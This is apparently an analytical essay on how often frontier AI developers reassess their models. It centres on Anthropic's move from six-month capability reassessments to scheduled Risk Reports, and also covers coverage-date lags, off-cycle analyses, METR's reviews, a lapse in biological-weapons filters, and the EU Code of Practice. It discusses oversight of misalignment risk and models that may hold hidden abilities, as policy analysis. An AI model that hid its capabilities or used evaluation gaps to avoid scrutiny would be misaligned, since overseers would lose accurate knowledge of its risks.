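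However, part of the benefit of a longer interval requires the extra time only once. After a team has built a good scaffold and learned which prompts work, it can reuse both three months later with little extra work, while the drawback of a longer interval recurs every round. A company could have spent one long round improving its methods and then returned to testing every quarter, updating the scaffold as it went. The case for long intervals is stronger for human trials, which take as much recruiting and grading the tenth time as the first.

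But if a short interval forces staff to reuse old methods without updating them, it defeats the purpose of a clause about new ones.

A light check halfway between full assessments avoids much of this trade-off if it uses the best public scaffolds available at the time. Anthropic could have kept such a check in 2024. Google already uses automated benchmarks to judge whether a later version of a model needs a new risk assessment.

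How much the light check helps depends on the probability p that it detects a real jump. With a full test every six months and nothing in between, the average wait after a jump is three months. Adding a light check at the halfway point reduces the average to 3 − 1.5p months. If the check detects 80% of jumps, the average wait is 1.8 months, close to the 1.5 months that a full test every quarter would give. If it detects only 20%, the average is 2.7 months, only slightly better than with no check.

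For hacking, a high value of p is realistic if the check includes enough exercises. A fourfold gain would add 10 points to Heron's score. If each check drew a new random set of 50 exercises, the difference between two checks would have a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the gain itself. With 200 exercises, the standard error would be about 5 points. Reusing the same exercises would reduce it further, as long as the answers hadn't leaked. False alarms are acceptable if they lead to a closer look first, but less so if each one starts a month of full testing.

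For biological weapons, p is probably much lower, since automated tests barely showed the gain that appeared in Claude Opus 4.5's human trial. A trial with a handful of participants might do better, but the results would be noisy, and biosecurity experts would still have to grade the plans. In this domain, a developer that wants to wait six months needs a larger buffer instead, which means applying the stronger safeguards at a lower score.

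## Scheduled risk reports in place of accumulated-progress triggers

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to reassess models after six months' worth of new post-training methods. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic also dropped the rule based on a fourfold increase in effective compute, and the comprehensive assessment that either rule could trigger. The new interval is similar to the old one, but it sets a deadline for publishing a document rather than for testing models.

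### What a Risk Report requires

In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes the catastrophic risks it considers, the evidence about what its models can do, its safeguards, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and the company publishes a redacted version.

The policy lets staff choose the tests. Anthropic must give evaluation results for each model the report covers, and it promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. But it doesn't have to rerun any evaluation for a new report. If the company behind the hypothetical model Heron had this policy, it could reuse January's score of 20 out of 50 in an August report, provided staff still found the result informative. Version 2.2 would have called for a new round of tests after six months,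 with current scaffolds and fine-tuning, plus a forecast of later gains.

Anthropic has made four small revisions to Version 3.0, most recently *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Outside the changelog, neither 3.0 nor 3.4 mentions fine-tuning, scaffolding or elicitation as a reason to reassess a model. Staff may well consider them when writing a report, but the policy no longer prompts them to.

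The new rule is stricter in other ways. Version 2.2 used the word "routinely", which set no firm maximum gap between assessments, whereas anyone can check the time between two Risk Reports by comparing their publication dates. The new rule also covers every model sold to the public, including older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4, which the shared clock let Anthropic skip. Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

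The table compares the three versions.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the calendar requires | A comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated methods | A published Risk Report every 3–6 months | The same |
| Public models covered | The model under assessment | All those on sale at publication | All those on sale at a date up to 30 days before publication |
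| What else can require a new analysis | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or the officer's decision | A public model significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report, or a riskier internal model | A public model significantly more capable than all those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, or a riskier internal model |

### Analyses between reports

Anthropic doesn't have to write a full Risk Report for each new model. In two situations, it promises a shorter, off-cycle analysis of a single model, which it can include in the system card, the document it publishes about a model at release.

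It must produce the first kind when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than earlier ones. This works for a new flagship but badly for the gains the old calendar clause covered. Heron's April fine-tuning produced new weights, so the company would have to decide whether scoring 25 instead of 20 counted as significantly more capable. The June tools didn't change the weights, so arguably the company deployed no new model. When a stranger publishes a better prompting method, the company deploys nothing. Heron could therefore pass the score at which stronger safeguards are required without an off-cycle analysis.

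The comparison has also become easier to satisfy. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new public model with those in the most recent Risk Report, so the baseline did not change between reports. In version 3.4, it compares the model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in system cards. (The change probably dates from version 3.3 in May, when Anthropic said it had refined its approach to off-cycle updates.) If Heron's developer publishes a card with a risk analysis in April, it can compare July's version (29 exercises) with April's (25) instead of January's (20). It might reasonably call each step small, although together they total nine exercises. Under version 2.2, only a comprehensive assessment moved the baseline.

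The newer wording is sensible because once a company has analysed a very capable model in detail, it gains little by repeating the analysis for each slightly weaker model it releases before the next report. The problem arises when a series of modest upgrades also moves the baseline against which each new upgrade is compared.

The second kind of analysis covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. It is due within 30 days of the company determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has publicly analysed. Because the trigger is a judgement about risk, a powerful new scaffold around an existing internal model could count. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, and outsiders can't tell how long staff took to reach it. The clause also doesn't cover weapons risks. If staff learned that a new technique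 made an old public model much more useful to someone developing a biological weapon, neither off-cycle clause would require Anthropic to publish anything before its next report, though the company might well act on the discovery anyway.

### Up to seven months

Version 3.0 required each Risk Report to cover the models on sale when the report was published. Since July 2026, Anthropic has instead described its models and practices as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said it wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, which was hard if staff had to add very recent changes at short notice. Its testers had complained of similar pressure under the three-month rule in 2024.

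The 30 days add to the interval. Suppose a company publishes one report at time P₁, with coverage date C₁, and the next at P₂. A change made just after C₁ need not appear until P₂, so the wait is

P₂ − C₁ = (P₁ − C₁) + (P₂ − P₁).

The first term is at most 30 days and the second at most six months, so the longest wait is about seven months. If reports come every six months and the first term is always the full 30 days, a change that is equally likely to fall on any day waits four months on average. With reports every three months, the longest wait is about four months and the average is two and a half.

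Anthropic published its August 2026 report on the 14th with a coverage date of 15 July, using the whole allowance the first time it could. If the company takes the full six months again, a change made on 16 July will not have to appear in a Risk Report until 14 February 2027, 213 days later. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a coverage date a month back would have seemed fine a year earlier, but "Now it seems like quite a while".

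The post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* report points out that the August report's coverage date preceded the release of Claude Opus 5. The model's system card is dated 24 July, nine days after the coverage date and three weeks before the report's publication, so readers of the report could use a Claude model that it did not have to cover. The system card partly filled this gap, and a customer who wants the evaluation results for one model would look there anyway, but an improvement to an older model normally gets no system card.

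The published account can be at most seven months old, but the policy doesn't require the tests behind it to be rerun, so it sets no limit on how old their results can be.

### The first two reports

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on the newest and strongest models. Its chapter on misalignment is nearly sixty pages long, excluding the appendix, and deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The section on all other models takes up about a page. The chapter lists four limitations, including that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. None of the chapter's headings concerns improvements to a model after its release. Headings are only a rough guide to a chapter's contents, but if Anthropic had retested its older models with new scaffolds, it would probably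 have given the results a heading.

Concentrating on the strongest models is defensible for misalignment, because a weaker model with less access to the company's systems has fewer opportunities to do harm. It would be a worse approach for weapons risks, because some older models have weaker safeguards.

The report publicly covered an internal model, which Anthropic had said it would probably not do under version 2.2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release the model, called Model 2. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Without the report, outsiders would have had no way to learn that the strongest Claude model was not for sale.

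Periodic reports can also reveal problems that no capability test would find. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback. Anthropic disclosed this in its August report, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. An internal setting had switched off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations on the platforms. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to review the conversations and found no clear malicious use. In its February report, published while the filters were off, Anthropic had not treated these platforms as a source of risk.

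The policy requires each report to review changes in safeguards since the last one, which gives Anthropic a regular occasion to admit such failures. The policy does not require the reports to review how much more capable the existing models have become.

Between reports, system cards provide some updates. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated its August judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low rather than very low, and referred readers to the Risk Report for the reasons. It also made a new judgement that Fable 5.1 was speeding up the company's own research in line with current trends. These updates are useful, but such a card accompanies a new model, so the assessment of an older model stays as it was in the last report.

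### When outsiders can check a report

METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in both reports. Its review of the February report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with its updated review. The old policy had no regular process in which an outsider with access to private material publicly disputed the company's reasoning.

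The reviews take time, however. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the August report's coverage date. If Anthropic had chosen the three-month end of its range, its next report would have been due nine days after the review. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

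That threshold requires AI to have plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic illustrates doubling with effective compute, the measure it no longer uses to schedule tests. If normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81, because two years of progress would happen in one.

Zinner (2026) describes what happened next in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, an article that credits a bot as co-author but quotes Anthropic's filings directly. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold,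 "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page or in its newsroom.

This was probably the most important change in Anthropic's assessment since August, and investors learned of it from a securities filing before the next Risk Report was due. The off-cycle clause did not clearly apply, because it concerns an internal model that the company already has, but Anthropic based its determination on models it expected to have. The company said further reports would follow.

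Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that, at the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. During such a pause, the off-cycle clause for public models has few new releases to apply to, and the scheduled report becomes the main occasion for reconsidering the models customers already use.

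### The case for looser commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy within Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals that the company tries to meet.

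Anthropic makes two related arguments in the policy itself. First, if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Second, specific controls written in advance for models that don't exist yet turn out to be "overly rigid". Anthropic therefore replaced many requirements with public goals, which it hopes will still act as a "forcing function" by making staff find time for work they would otherwise put off.

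These arguments are stronger for a promise to stop training, which could make a company lose its place in the market, than for a promise to retest a model twice a year, which takes staff time and gives rivals little advantage. The six-month clause also fixed only when to test and left staff free to choose the techniques. Anthropic could have accepted everything Karnofsky says about hard commitments and still kept a deadline for retesting, just as it kept one for publishing.

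The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) cautiously welcomed the new policy. It thought Risk Reports would make Anthropic more transparent, although they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It worried most that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Whether the change did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how those companies reacted.

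Mowshowitz was harsher. He credited Anthropic with announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but held that it had still broken them and that people had relied on them. In a companion post on the details, he called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", though he counted the periodic Risk Reports among the few soft commitments that seemed to matter most. "Soft commitment" seems a fair description of the calendar rule as it now stands. Everyone will notice if a Risk Report is late, but Anthropic can publish one on time having retested very little.

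### Other developers and the EU code

Of the other policies in METR's December 2025 comparison, only Naver's and Microsoft's gave an interval in months. Microsoft's twice-yearly check for post-training gains is the closest remaining equivalent to Anthropic's old clause, unless Microsoft has since changed its wording. Google and OpenAI tied reassessment to events, and neither set a deadline for reassessing a model it had not changed.

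The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets an interval that these policies lack. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer sends a report on each of its riskiest models to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. If a model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the developer must update the report at least every six months.

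The code lets a developer skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it as the developer's top model within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to a model that has already been through the process. The first exception gives a developer an incentive not to test thoroughly, since it is easier to believe that a model hasn't changed if nobody has retested it.

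The code also calls for an update whenever a developer has reason to think its earlier safety case no longer holds. Its examples, which are close to what Anthropic's old clause covered, include further post-training, access to new tools, more compute at inference, and advances in testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results. The last example could cover a scaffold published by someone outside the company, which Anthropic's off-cycle clauses do not. If the developer made the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

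Developers who sign the code also agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, and they may define these by elapsed time. A developer could bring back a quarterly check, or it could use training compute or stages of development instead and have no set testing date.

Like a Risk Report, the six-monthly update has a deadline. But the update goes privately to the AI Office, which can ask questions, while the public can read Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, so each has a six-month deadline in Europe for its strongest models, regardless of its own policy. Meta declined to sign, and METR found no interval in months in Meta's policy.
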